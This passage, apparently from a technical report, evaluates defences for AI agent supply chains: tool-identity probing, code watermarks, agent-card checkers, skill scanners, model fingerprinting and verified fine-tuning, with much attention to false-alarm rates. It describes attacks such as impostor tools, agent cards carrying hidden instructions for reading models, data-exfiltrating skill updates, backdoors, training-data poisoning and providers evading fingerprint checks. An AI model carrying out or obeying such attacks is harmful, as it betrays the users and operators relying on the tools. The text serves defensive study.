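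The firm can't know the margin in advance, because it depends on what the attacker changed. If a replacement gives the right answers to 90 per cent of inputs, eight random probes will miss the difference 43 per cent of the time, and 32 probes about 3 per cent of the time. If it gives wrong answers only to inputs outside the bank, the margin within the bank is zero, and drawing more probes from it won't help.

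### Trials with altered tools

Chen and colleagues first tested ProbeID on stored responses from real tools. In each of 450 cases, they hid a genuine tool among eight squatters that copied its description but returned its answers with changed values or a missing field. ProbeID chose the genuine tool in 95.6 per cent of cases. Methods that match descriptions chose it in 11 per cent, the same as guessing at random.

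The comparison shows that a copied description can't be used to tell which tool is genuine. It doesn't show that ProbeID is better than other ways of comparing answers, because checking for exact equality did equally well on these stored responses. In a similar test with four squatters, checking only the type and length of each response gave the right answer 93 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent for ProbeID.

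The 95.6 per cent figure also depends on making the program choose in every case. When the researchers set the thresholds according to their theory, the program made no mistakes but answered in only 69 of the 450 cases. Each case had at most 12 probes, which in most cases was too few to justify a confident choice under the theory.

They next tried the check in a working agent, on 16 tasks that used servers for mathematics, unit conversion, and medical and scientific calculations. The agent used genuine servers in one condition and altered versions with the same names in the other. The researchers repeated each of the agent's calls on a genuine server where they could, and counted a task as tainted if the agent had received any value that the genuine server would not have returned.

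| Servers | ProbeID | Calls with wrong values | Tainted tasks | Refused calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Off | 0 of 1,388 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Genuine | On | 0 of 1,347 | 0 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | Off | 93 of 1,476 | 15 of 16 | 0 |
| Altered | On | 20 of 1,159 | 9 of 16 | 102 |

The benchmark's own task-success score was 100 per cent in all four conditions, so it did not detect the wrong values.

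All 20 wrong values that ProbeID failed to catch came from two tools. One computes the determinant of a matrix that the agent has stored under a name. The probes used names of matrices that nobody had created, so the genuine and altered tools both returned a message that the matrix did not exist. The other tool converts several quantities at once, and the program generated only seven different probes for it, none of which involved the altered conversions. Both replacements matched every stored answer, so ProbeID would have accepted them no matter how many of its probes it used. Probes that created a matrix before requesting its determinant might have exposed the altered determinant tool.

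The check used about 500 probe calls each time, which can take minutes with a slow remote tool. Comparing answers by exact equality used only 32 probes per check and left 8 tasks tainted. Exact equality needs fewer probes on tools like these because one wrong field makes the whole answer count as wrong. But the researchers chose that setting after seeing earlier results, and exact equality can fail badly on tools whose answers vary. One tool added an unlisted timestamp to every response, so even genuine answers never matched the record, and the threshold rose until any replacement passed.

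In the agent trial, the benign controls were the same servers that had supplied the stored answers, so the absence of refusals shows that ProbeID accepted unchanged tools. In a further study, Chen and colleagues simulated some legitimate updates. They fixed the rules and changes in advance, then applied them to 38 read-only tools. ProbeID ignored a change in number format and field order. It refused all 16 tools whose answers were affected by rewritten error messages, and five of the seven locally run tools affected by an added field.

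In the same study, ProbeID accepted replacements for 14 of 22 locally run tools even though the replacements gave wrong answers to about one input in twenty. It was therefore more likely to refuse a harmless new field than a replacement that was occasionally wrong. After seeing these results, the researchers added a stricter version. It refused all of those replacements, but also every legitimate update they tried that changed an answer. They consider such refusals correct for this kind of test and expect the user to record a new set of answers after each approved update. ProbeID can recognise Dana's tool under a new name, but it can't determine whether a change in the tool's answers is an improvement.

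### Tools that changed under a fixed version

Chen and colleagues tested how often real tools change without an announced update. They fixed the versions of 16 published MCP servers, then sent the same probes to 59 tools on these servers eleven times over eleven weeks and recorded the answers. Excluding three changes caused by the test setup, the answers from seven tools changed by more than their normal variation.

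| Tools | What changed |
|---|---|
| Three weather tools | The weather data |
| One tool that recommends Amazon Web Services documentation | Its answers moved gradually, from a distance of 0.10 after a day to 1.00 by day 55 |
| Three tools on reinstalled servers | The wording of their error messages |

The last three changed because the servers depend on a library whose version was not fixed. When the researchers reinstalled the servers at the same version numbers, the installer fetched version 4.4.3 of that library, and the error messages changed form. Fixing the versions of all the dependencies would prevent this, but it would not help with the documentation tool, because that tool gets its answers from an outside service.

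Chen and colleagues describe the weather changes as legitimate and see no evidence of malice in the others, but nobody has independently judged whether any of the seven was benign. The proportion of 7 in 59 is therefore not a rate of false alarms or of attacks. The researchers chose servers with reputable publishers and probed only read-only tools, so other servers may change more or less often.

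A version of ProbeID with up to 32 probes, later applied to the final set of answers, rejected three of the seven changed tools and one other tool that had timed out. Three of the four changed tools it accepted had only one stored probe. With one probe, the threshold was higher than the largest possible distance, so ProbeID could not have rejected these tools whatever their answers were.

### Marks in copied agent code

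ProbeID can recognise a renamed tool only while the tool's answers stay the same. Someone might copy Dana's agent code, have a language model rewrite it, and sell it under another name. *What Survives Self-Evolution* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a hidden mark in the original code would still be detectable in the copy's behaviour.

One study used an agent that looks for objects in a simulated household. Its code includes a table of 61 kinds of object and the places where each is usually found. When several places are about equally likely, a secret key decides their order in the table. With one key, the agent looks for an apple on the side table, then in the fridge and then on the dining table. The owner can watch a suspect agent play at least 40 games and test whether its search order fits the owner's key unusually well compared with 199 other keys.

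Li and colleagues then ran the marked code through programs that, without information about the mark, repeatedly prompt a language model for improvements and keep the versions that score best. The mark was still detectable in 62 of 76 copies whose tool code had changed, but the result depended heavily on which model did the rewriting. With one of the programs, the mark survived in 34 of 35 copies rewritten by Qwen3.6 and in none of the six rewritten by gpt-oss-120b, which tended to replace most of the table with a comment saying that the table was unchanged. The program saved that shortened version.

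False alarms were rare. The test flagged one of 1,400 cases in which the code had never contained a marked table. It also flagged 35 of 6,268 cases in which someone else had independently built an agent from the same public data. With 100,000 comparison keys and a stricter threshold, it flagged none of those 6,268.

The researchers also gave the models explicit instructions, this time without selecting the best versions. When they asked Qwen3.6 to make the code look like a different program, it usually renamed the table but preserved 89 per cent of the secret ordering. When they asked it to clean up the code, 5 per cent remained. A variant of the table that used numbers instead of place names kept 52 per cent after the disguise request and nothing after the clean-up. Two other models, however, removed most of the mark when asked to disguise the code. A maintainer could easily ask for a clean-up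 without knowing the mark exists.

If Dana found her mark in a competitor's agent, she would have good evidence of copying, provided she could prove she had chosen the key before releasing her code. If she didn't find it, the competitor might have written the agent independently, removed the mark on purpose, or removed it by accident while tidying the code.

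## Do the benign control cases represent real changes?

A false alarm rate covers only the legitimate cases that were tested. ProbeID, for example, accepted unchanged servers but rejected most of the locally run tools whose answers had gained a harmless field. A firm that knew only the first result would not expect Dana's next update to cause a false alarm.

The choice of controls can also determine which of the four definitions of "unchanged" appears to work best. Requiring an exact match raises no false alarms when the controls are untouched copies, but it flags every real update as a change and so can't distinguish legitimate updates from attacks.

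### Five kinds of control

| Control | What a good result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| An untouched original | The test tolerates an artifact that hasn't changed | How it treats any change |
| A matched pair that differs only in the attack | The alarm comes from the attack, not from the artifact's subject or style | How it treats a legitimate change to the same artifact |
| A constructed legitimate change | The test tolerates changes that the researchers thought of | Whether developers make such changes, and how often |
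| A change from a real release | The test tolerates what developers actually do | Whether the change was legitimate, unless somebody checks |
| A deliberately mismatched key or reference | A match depends on having the right key or reference | How the test treats changes to the right artifact |

Most of the tests described so far use untouched originals or constructed changes, such as DiFR's noisy servers, API-TAIL's calibration settings and the harmless `priority` field in the SchemaCaps trial. The eleven-week study of published MCP servers recorded real changes, but nobody independently judged whether they were benign.

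### Untouched agent cards and altered copies

Agents can find one another through Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that Google released in April 2025. An agent's provider publishes an *agent card*, a file that gives the agent's name, description, skills and address. Another agent's language model reads the card to decide whether to use the service, so an attacker may put false claims or hidden instructions in the card. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) presents SecCard, a checker that uses a separate language model to classify cards as benign, suspicious or malicious.

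The researchers searched 36.1 million internet domains for cards and found 310 valid ones. Two annotators classed 282 of them as benign. The researchers picked 60 benign cards at random, made ten copies of each and added a different attack to each copy, which gave 600 altered cards. They used the 60 originals as controls. The best judge, GPT-5.5, detected 97.0 per cent of the altered cards and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals (1.7 per cent).

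This design combines untouched originals with matched pairs. The judge saw each attacked card both with and without the attack, so it could not score well by, for example, distrusting every agent that deals in cryptocurrency.

However, none of the controls was a card that its provider had legitimately changed, and some of the attacks resemble honest changes. One attack redirects users to a different address, as Dana might when she moves to her company's domain. Another adds a skill that doesn't fit the agent's stated purpose, as a growing company might. Therefore, the 1.7 per cent figure doesn't show how often SecCard would flag an honest upgrade or move.

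It may not even describe untouched cards in general. The researchers also ran the judges on all 282 benign cards:

| Judge | False alarms on the 60 controls | False alarms on all 282 benign cards |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.0% | 25.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 6.7% | 28.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.0% | 45.7% |

All nine judges in the study flagged a smaller share of the 60 controls than of the full 282 cards. Luck could explain the gap for GPT-5.5, which flagged 14 of the 282, because about one in six random samples of 60 would include at most one of those. Luck can't plausibly explain the gap for Claude Haiku 4.5, which flagged only nine controls, while a random sample of 60 would include about 27 of the cards it flagged. Either the controls were easier than the other cards, or something else differed between the two experiments.

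### What zero false alarms can mean

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) tests SkillFortify, a scanner for agent skills, on 540 skills generated by a program. The scanner flagged 250 of the 270 malicious skills and none of the 270 benign ones.

No alarms in 270 cases doesn't prove a rate of zero. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For *x* alarms among *n* controls, with *p* = *x*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the ends of the 95 per cent Wilson interval, the kind that Bhardwaj uses, are

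[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

When there are no alarms, the lower end of the interval is zero and the upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²). For 270 controls, the upper end is 3.84/273.84, or 1.4 per cent. If the true rate were 1.4 per cent, 270 controls would still produce no alarms about 2 per cent of the time. For SecCard's one alarm in 60, the interval runs from 0.3 to 8.9 per cent, so the true rate could be five times the reported one.

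The formula assumes that the controls are independent. Suppose a generator fills in 30 templates nine times each, and all the skills from one template get the same verdict. The firm then has 30 independent controls instead of 270, and the upper end rises from 1.4 to 11 per cent.

The interval also applies only to the population from which the controls were drawn. SkillFortify checks for suspicious patterns, and the generator produced benign skills without them. Bhardwaj acknowledges this and calls real installations "the sterner test", because legitimate skills routinely run other programs and use the network.

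*MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) has since reported an independent test of SkillFortify on skills from held-out sources. The tool flagged 49.9 per cent of the benign skills and detected only 25.3 per cent of the malicious ones. In one source, it flagged 272 of 455 benign skills, or 60 per cent, with an interval from 55 to 64 per cent. Some of those skills may have been mislabelled as benign, but mislabelling would have to be very common to bring the false-alarm rate near 1.4 per cent. Testing thousands more generated skills would not have revealed the problem, because it would only have narrowed the interval for generated skills.

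The independent test included material related to SkillFortify's own benchmark. Without that material, the detection rate was even lower and the false alarm rate was higher.

Another scanner, SkillSpector, flagged 0.6 per cent of benign skills in the same comparison, but it detected none of the malicious ones. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a false alarm rate of 42.4 per cent for SkillSpector on a different set of likely-benign skills. The settings may have differed too, since *MaliciousSkillBench* used only the scanner's static mode. A firm can't rely on either figure without knowing which benign skills and settings produced it.

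### Popular skills as controls

In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) compared 3,944 malicious skills with 4,000 real ones that they treated as benign. The malicious set includes 3,214 skills that they generated and kept only after confirming the attack when an agent ran the skill. Another 703 came from public sources, and 27 came from the test suites of existing scanners.

The benign skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, a public marketplace. Guo and colleagues argue that false alarms on these would affect the most users, and that attackers most often imitate them. Their results for five of the detectors were:

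| Detector | Malicious skills detected | Benign skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with a language model | 98.4% | 937 (23.4%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 82 (2.1%) |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 4 (0.1%) |

Guo and colleagues attribute many of the false alarms to legitimate skills that install helper programs, run commands or ask for access tokens. SkillFortify's generated controls did not include difficult cases like these.

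The benchmark's attacks and benign skills are not matched pairs, though. The generated attacks use names, descriptions and structure from skills on another marketplace, SkillsMP, and a language model wrote them. They may therefore differ from the benign skills in style and origin as well as in the attack. A closer control would be a skill that the same model wrote from the same template without an attack.

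The benign labels are also weaker than the malicious ones. Two security researchers read every malicious skill from public sources before including it. Guo and colleagues accepted the benign skills because they were popular and had passed the marketplace's own screening. A detector that works like that screening has an advantage, because the skills the detector would flag may already have been removed.

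Most importantly, the benchmark contains single versions of skills, not updates. It can show how often a scanner would flag Invoice Reader when first scanning it, but not how often a change detector would flag the update to version 1.5.

*SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing real changes. Each of its 388 pairs keeps the user's request and the agent's permissions the same while something about the skill changes. In 99 pairs the version changes, and some of these use real security updates from OpenClaw, an agent framework. In one case, the agent selects the repaired version, but a saved link still runs the old one, which includes private version-control data in a file it publishes. The update is legitimate and the unchanged code does the harm, so a rule of distrusting every change would lead to the wrong choice.

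*SkillLifeBench* also pairs 77 faulty configurations with 77 benign ones that the researchers constructed. The benign ones test whether an attempted repair breaks something that was working, which is often the main harm from a false alarm.

### Unmarked models and wrong keys

A test for copying needs different controls, because a false alarm means wrongly accusing someone of using another person's work. *REDACT* (Xu, He and Fung, 2026) adds harmless habits, such as a fixed action at the start of each task, to the records that an agent publishes of its work. A model trained on those records may show the same habit when the owner of the records sends it an activation phrase.

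The researchers fine-tuned two small Qwen models on marked records and ran each model 25 times on each of 20 tasks. For the two habits that did not depend on earlier events, they detected the mark in 93.6 to 100 per cent of runs. The false alarm rate, measured on the original Qwen models, which had never seen the records, was at most 1.9 per cent. Two habits that appeared only after an error or a tool's response produced no false alarms, but their detection rate was only 16 to 32 per cent.

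The original model is an untouched control, but an innocent competitor accused of copying has probably trained its model on somebody's agent records. That training might have taught the model to check its environment before starting a task, which is similar to one of the marks. A model fine-tuned on unmarked records would therefore be a better control.

The owner can test the activation phrase with two mismatched controls, sending a marked model either no phrase or a wrong one. If the habit still appears, the phrase isn't what triggers it, and the owner has less reason to assume that innocent models lack the habit. Similarly, the test for marks in copied agent code compared the owner's key with 199 others.

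The 500 runs per model also repeat the same 20 tasks, so they provide much less evidence than 500 independent suspects would. Xu and colleagues recommend human review when the stakes are high, and treat a detected mark as statistical evidence, not proof of ownership.

### A control set for Invoice Reader

The firm could combine these designs to test a checker on the three legitimate changes. The set below is a synthesis, not a published standard:

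| Change | Legitimate case: accept | Attack twin: reject | Evidence for the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | Version 1.5 adds a currency setting and rewrites the description | The same release also copies each invoice to an outside address | The difference in source code, and network traffic when the tool runs in isolation |
| Move | Dana's company publishes version 1.5 with a notice signed by her old key | A stranger publishes an altered version 1.5 with the same description and a notice signed by another key | The old public key, and the marketplace's record of the transfer |
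| Conversion | Dana publishes a labelled 4-bit copy of the approved model | Somebody alters the 4-bit copy to misread one supplier's invoices | A rebuild from the recorded recipe, and tests on that supplier's invoices |

The firm should add an untouched copy of version 1.4 and confirm that the checker accepts it. It should also confirm that this copy does not match another tool's reference.

In each row, the twins should be as alike as possible apart from the attack. If every malicious upgrade has a clumsy description, a checker may learn to recognise clumsy writing instead of the attack. The firm should write down the expected verdicts before it runs the test, or it may be tempted to reclassify an unexpected result.

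A checker that pins version 1.4 would reject all six cases, including the three legitimate ones. A check on authority would accept the malicious upgrade if the tool already had permission to send data anywhere. Detecting the stranger's copy may require evidence from outside the package. SkillFortify detected only four of eight impostors with lookalike names, because it had no list of genuine names to compare them with.

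These six cases can expose a checker that doesn't work as intended, but they can't provide a useful false alarm rate. To estimate that rate, the firm needs many real examples of each legitimate change from different developers. Bringing the upper end of the interval down to 1 per cent would take about 380 independent upgrades with no alarms.

The firm should also calculate a separate false-alarm rate for each kind of change. If a checker flags none of 280 upgrades but flags 10 of 20 honest account changes, the combined rate is only 3.3 per cent, even though the checker blocks half the developers who change accounts.

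### Who should label real updates

Two reviewers who didn't build the checker should label each update without seeing the checker's verdict. The annotators of the 310 agent cards did this and agreed on 300. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were about whether a card was benign or merely suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion.

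However, they judged only the text of the cards, so "benign" didn't mean that the agent behaved as described. To label a tool update, reviewers should also see what changed in the code, what the new version does when it runs, and what the tool is supposed to do. *SkillSentry* (2026) describes two helpful checks: whether an effect disappears when the skill is switched off, and whether the advertised task requires that effect. In its trials, scanners that used a language model or an agent to judge skills flagged 43 to 54 per cent of the benign skills in a benchmark where legitimate skills often need extensive authority.

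Developers can explain why they made a change, but they have a stake in whether it is judged legitimate. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026) describes a library whose maintainers publish their reasons for dismissing scanner warnings. They treat a warning as a known false alarm if a skill merely reads its own access key and calls its own service. They left a similar rule out of their count of false alarms because one of its warnings had been right. Reviewers can check these reasons against the code, so developers should explain their changes but leave the decision about legitimacy to reviewers.

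The reviewers will also need a label for updates that are unsafe but not hostile. The scanner in *SkillSecurer* flagged 45 of 130 likely-benign skills (35 per cent) and reported 87 problems in them. The study's human reviewers supported 74 of those findings, which the researchers interpret as unintended vulnerabilities, not attacks. *SkillSecurer* calls the share of unsupported findings (15 per cent) a false positive rate and compares it with other scanners' rates per skill, but the two measures have different denominators.

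Labels on attacks need checking too. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) traces 65 apparent detector misses to six skills that the researchers consider wrongly labelled as malicious. Two of the six came from MalSkillBench's generated set, and their files contained no malicious content.

Each label should include a date and a record of the evidence, so that reviewers can revise it. A reviewer who tested the ModHeader browser extension only by running it might reasonably have called it benign, because its hidden code was dormant.

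## How sensitive should a test be?

Good controls show how often a test errs at a given threshold, but the firm still has to choose the threshold. Suppose it runs each new version of Invoice Reader on sample invoices and counts how often the answers differ from the approved version's. Honest versions differ on 2 per cent of invoices and tampered ones on 6 per cent. Those two figures are invented, and the rates below follow from them:

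| Sample invoices | Alarm if more than | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 differ | 94% | 32% |
| 100 | 4 differ | 72% | 5% |
| 100 | 6 differ | 39% | 0.4% |
| 400 | 16 differ | 95% | 0.3% |

With 100 invoices, some untampered versions show five differences by chance and some tampered ones show only three, so the firm will misjudge a few versions at any threshold. Raising the threshold from 2 to 6 nearly eliminates false alarms, but the firm then misses three in five tampered versions.

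The same trade-off appears in real data. Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025), in *One Detector Fits All*, trained a program to recognise malicious Python packages and ran it on 91,949 releases published on PyPI over 37 days. Of these, 216 were known to be malicious. At a threshold set for a 1 per cent false alarm rate, the program caught 180 of them and raised 781 false alarms. At 0.1 per cent, it made about 92 correct detections and raised about 81 false alarms (averages of 2.48 and 2.18 a day). The stricter threshold removed nine-tenths of the false alarms and about half of the detections.

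Montaruli and colleagues recommend a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent for PyPI and 10 per cent for a company's security team, because the team has far fewer packages to watch. On PyPI, a rate of 10 per cent would mean about 250 false alarms a day. At a multinational company with 1,596 packages, the program raised about 46 false alarms in total, or 1.24 a day. That is 3 per cent of the packages, although the researchers had set the threshold for 10 per cent. A threshold chosen on one collection of packages can therefore give a different false alarm rate on another.

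### Improving both rates at once

The last row of the table shows that increasing the number of queries from 100 invoices to 400 improves both rates, because chance matters less. But extra invoices, like extra probes in ProbeID, help only if some of them trigger the altered behaviour.

Training on better examples of normal and malicious behaviour also helps. Montaruli and colleagues first trained their program on a standard research collection, then added real PyPI releases from an earlier period and malicious packages that they had disguised. At the 1 per cent setting, detections rose from 147 to 180 of the 216 malicious releases, while false alarms fell from 798 to 781.

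The firm can also ask publishers to declare a narrower range of permitted changes. Suppose Dana states that version 1.5 uses the same model and number format as before, and honest versions of that kind differ on only 0.5 per cent of invoices. With 100 invoices and a threshold of 2, the firm would still detect 94 per cent of tampered versions, but its false alarm rate would fall from 32 to 1.4 per cent. Similarly, a verifier of quantized files can detect smaller alterations if it knows which build environments produced them.

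Changing the threshold can't fix a test that gives attacks and honest cases similar scores. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports a trial of Cisco's scanner for MCP tools on 1,907 agent sessions. The scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of the malicious sessions and 16.3 per cent of the others, so an alarm was no evidence of an attack. It reads only the list of tools that a server advertises, so it misses changes to the code behind them. The comparison may slightly understate the scanner's accuracy, because the other sessions include ones labelled dormant, and in some of those the server may have been altered without the attack taking effect.

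### The arithmetic of rare attacks

Even a good test can produce mostly false alerts if attacks are rare. Suppose a marketplace receives 10,000 updates, of which 5 are malicious, and uses a checker with a detection rate of 97 per cent and a false alarm rate of 1.7 per cent. SecCard's best judge achieved these rates on altered agent cards and their originals. On average, the checker would flag 4.85 malicious updates (5 × 0.97) and about 170 honest ones (9,995 × 0.017).

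If *b* is the share of updates that are malicious, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is

*bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

| | *f* = 1.7% | *f* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious updates flagged | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Honest updates flagged | 170 | 10 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 2.8% | 33% |

The second column assumes the detection rate stays at 97 per cent. If the marketplace lowered its false-alarm rate only by raising the threshold, the detection rate would probably fall. At a detection rate of 50 per cent, it would flag 2.5 malicious updates and 10 honest ones, so only a fifth of its alerts would be real and it would miss half of the attacks.

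An alert from the original checker is still useful evidence. Before the check, a given update had a 1 in 2,000 chance of being malicious. After an alert, the chance is about 1 in 36, and after a pass it is about 1 in 65,000. But somebody has to examine 175 updates to find the five attacks.

For half of the alerts to be real, the false alarm rate has to be about as low as the share of malicious updates, which is 0.05 per cent here. *MalGuard* (2025) describes a detector that achieved roughly this rate on PyPI. It flagged 144 of 64,348 packages, and reviewers confirmed that 113 were malicious. Of the 31 false alarms, 25 were test demos and six were pranks. The reviewers examined only flagged packages, so the trial doesn't show how many attacks the detector missed.

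A small set of controls can't establish a very low false-alarm rate. Bhardwaj ran 270 controls without a false alarm, but the true rate could still be as high as 1.4 per cent. Lowering that upper limit to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,800 controls, again without a false alarm.

### What reviewers do when most alerts are false

PyPI's administrators introduced malware checks in 2020 and switched them off two years later. Vu, Newman and Meyers (2022) interviewed two members of PyPI's maintainer community for *A Benchmark Comparison of Python Malware Detection Approaches*. Both said the checks raised so many false alarms that they had little or no value.

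Each week, PyPI received about 20,000 releases and its administrators removed about 20 malicious packages. They were willing to spend about 20 minutes a week on reports, at roughly a minute each, so reports of real attacks alone would have filled that time. Vu and colleagues concluded that a check that runs after publication should have a false alarm rate of at most 0.001 per cent, or about one false alarm every five weeks. A check that blocks publication would need an even lower rate.

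The tools that Vu and colleagues tested flagged between 15 and 97 per cent of benign packages. When PyPI's own check scanned every Python file, it flagged 94 per cent of popular packages and 86 per cent of malicious ones. Requiring more alerts before flagging a package didn't help much. When the check scanned only installation scripts, for example, no malicious package triggered more than three alerts, so a threshold of four would have caught none of them.

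Outside researchers tolerate far more false alarms than the administrators do. They scan PyPI themselves, discard the false alarms and report the rest, partly because finding malware brings them publicity. Vu and colleagues suggest that these researchers may accept a false alarm rate of 15 per cent, at least for a while. The administrators accept that many attacks will get past automatic checks. They mainly want to remove frequent, low-effort attacks, and many malicious packages have almost no real downloads.

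According to *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026), which presents another detector for PyPI, analysts have to inspect more than 4,000 false alerts a week, and the resulting fatigue leads organisations to turn security tools off or set them permissively. Either response lowers the detection rate in practice, however well the tool scored on a benchmark.

PyPI's decision is strong evidence that administrators abandon a noisy tool, but three interviews can't show how reviewers' accuracy changes as false alerts increase. A better study would mix the same attacks with few or many false alerts and count how many attacks reviewers found in each case.

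### The Fingerprinting Paradox

A firm that wants to use few queries may choose test inputs for which small changes to a model are likely to change its output. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, studied this approach for image classifiers, models that assign a label to a picture. The owner of a classifier hands it to a hosting company and then sees only the label it returns for each picture. To check for tampering, the owner sends pictures called *fingerprints* and compares the labels with the original model's. In several methods, a program alters each picture until the model's top labels have nearly equal scores, so a small change to the weights can change which label it returns.

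Hoque and colleagues made 270 modified versions of nine classifiers and compared five fingerprinting methods with ordinary pictures. With one method, IBSF (intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting), 46 per cent of labels changed on average, compared with 7 per cent for ordinary pictures. To see ten changed labels, an owner would need about 22 queries on average with IBSF and 141 with ordinary pictures.

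The averages conceal large differences between kinds of modification. These are the results for two of the methods:

| Modification | IBSF labels changed | SSF labels changed | Ordinary labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization to between 8 and 4 bits | 61.04% | 18.76% | 21.09% |
| Back door | 76.25% | 30.61% | 6.44% |
| Attack on one chosen picture | 13.19% | 18.88% | 0.86% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer | 15.47% | 0.01% | 0.24% |

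Hoque and colleagues count quantization as tampering, so for them the 61 per cent is a success. A firm that permits quantization could infer from their figures that IBSF reacts more than four times as strongly to a legitimate change as to an attack on one picture, so a threshold high enough to accept a typical quantized copy would miss most attacks of that kind. However, the figures average over five levels of quantization, and an 8-bit copy probably changes fewer labels than a 4-bit one.

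The firm could avoid much of this problem by recording the expected labels from the approved quantized copy instead of the original. It could also look for inputs that react to attacks but not to quantization. Sensitive-sample fingerprinting (SSF) comes closer to this. Its pictures react to quantization slightly less often than ordinary pictures do, but they react about 20 times as often to an attack on one picture. They almost never react to fine-tuning of the last layer, so a firm that relied on them would miss harmful changes of that kind.

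Hoque and colleagues also prove that sensitive inputs are recognisable. Let an input's sensitivity be the probability that a modification, drawn at random from a chosen set, changes its label. Let Δ be the average sensitivity of fingerprints minus that of ordinary pictures. If the two kinds of picture were statistically identical, Δ would be zero. The best possible method of telling them apart has a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on fingerprints and on ordinary pictures) of at least

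(1 + |Δ|) / 2.

For IBSF, Δ was 0.387, so the balanced accuracy is at least 69 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A dishonest provider can exploit this to make the check much less effective.

Making fingerprints harder to recognise also made them less sensitive. When the researchers tightened the settings of one method, a detector recognised 72 per cent of its fingerprints, down from 95, but the share of labels that changed also fell, from 27 to 18 per cent. They then designed a method that concealed fingerprints better, but its fingerprints were hardly more sensitive than ordinary pictures. The researchers limit their conclusions to the methods, models and kinds of tampering they tested.

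### When honest error and tampering are far apart

The trade-off hardly arises if even the largest honest differences are much smaller than the smallest harmful ones. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a case. Its system, AFTUNE, is for customers who pay a cloud provider to fine-tune a model whose weights stay secret. The provider divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers and a few training steps. The provider gives the customer hashes of the numbers at the edges of each block before it knows which blocks the customer will check.

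The customer then picks some blocks, and a *trusted execution environment*, a protected part of a processor that the provider can't interfere with, repeats their calculations. It first checks that the stored numbers match the hashes. It then compares its own result, *ŷ*, with the recorded one, *y*, and raises an alarm if

‖*ŷ* − *y*‖ / ‖*y*‖ > *τ*,

where ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers and *τ* is the tolerance. Some tolerance is necessary because different hardware rounds differently.

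Jin and colleagues tested whether an attack could hide within the tolerance by searching for the smallest changes to the weights that would plant a back door or alter a chosen answer. These changes were orders of magnitude larger than ordinary rounding errors, so a wide range of tolerances would separate the two. The statistical test for rebuilt quantized files had no such wide range.

Jin and colleagues found the exception when they checked a model's answers instead of its training. If the model used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format, rounding errors overlapped in size with the smallest harmful changes to its intermediate results. With the 32-bit format float32, rounding errors were 3 to 4 orders of magnitude smaller, which restored a clear gap. They therefore treat float32 as the minimum precision for this check.

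With a suitable format, the customer mainly has to decide how many blocks to check. Jin and colleagues calculated these detection rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Attack | Blocks checked | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping half of the training steps | 5%, at random | 99.3% |
| Poisoning 10% of the training samples | 20%, at random | 35.9% |
| Poisoning 10% of the training samples | 10% of those that receive the data | 97.8% |
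| Altering 10% of the weights at one step | 50%, at random | 50.0% |

Checking more blocks catches more attacks and adds almost no false alarms, so the main drawback for the customer is the extra computing time. For a 14-billion-parameter model, recording the evidence made training 11 to 28 per cent slower, and checking one block took between 30 seconds and two minutes. Jin and colleagues infer from the size of the gap that false alarms are unlikely, but they did not estimate the rate from a large set of honest runs.

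### Responding to an uncertain result

When the gap is small, the firm can reduce the harm from errors by choosing its response to an alert carefully:

| Response | Cost if the alert is false | Cost if the alert is real | Suitable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the update | Users lose a legitimate update | Little | Attacks do severe or irreversible harm, and false alarms are rare |
| Ask a person | Review time, and less attention for later alerts | Depends on the reviewer | Alerts are few and the reviewer can see what changed |
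| Abstain and gather more evidence | A delay and more tests | Little, if the old version stays in use meanwhile | Waiting is safe and another test would add information |
| Log the result | Almost nothing | The attack continues until somebody reads the log | Harm is small and reversible, or builds up slowly |

In the marketplace example, blocking every flagged update would stop about 35 honest updates for each malicious one. If a wrongly blocked update costs 100 dollars, blocking is worthwhile only if stopping an attack saves more than 3,500 dollars. At a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, that threshold falls to about 200 dollars. Vu and colleagues say any check that blocks packages needs an appeal process. Blocking is easier to justify for an invalid signature, which honest publishers rarely produce, than for a high score on a statistical test.

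A common recommendation is to have a person approve changes. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, advises users to pin audited versions of servers and explicitly approve every version change. If each review takes 15 minutes, the marketplace's 175 alerts would take about 44 hours to review, while 15 alerts would take less than four. A narrower rule can reduce this work. SchemaCaps required about a third as many approvals of changed tools as full pinning.

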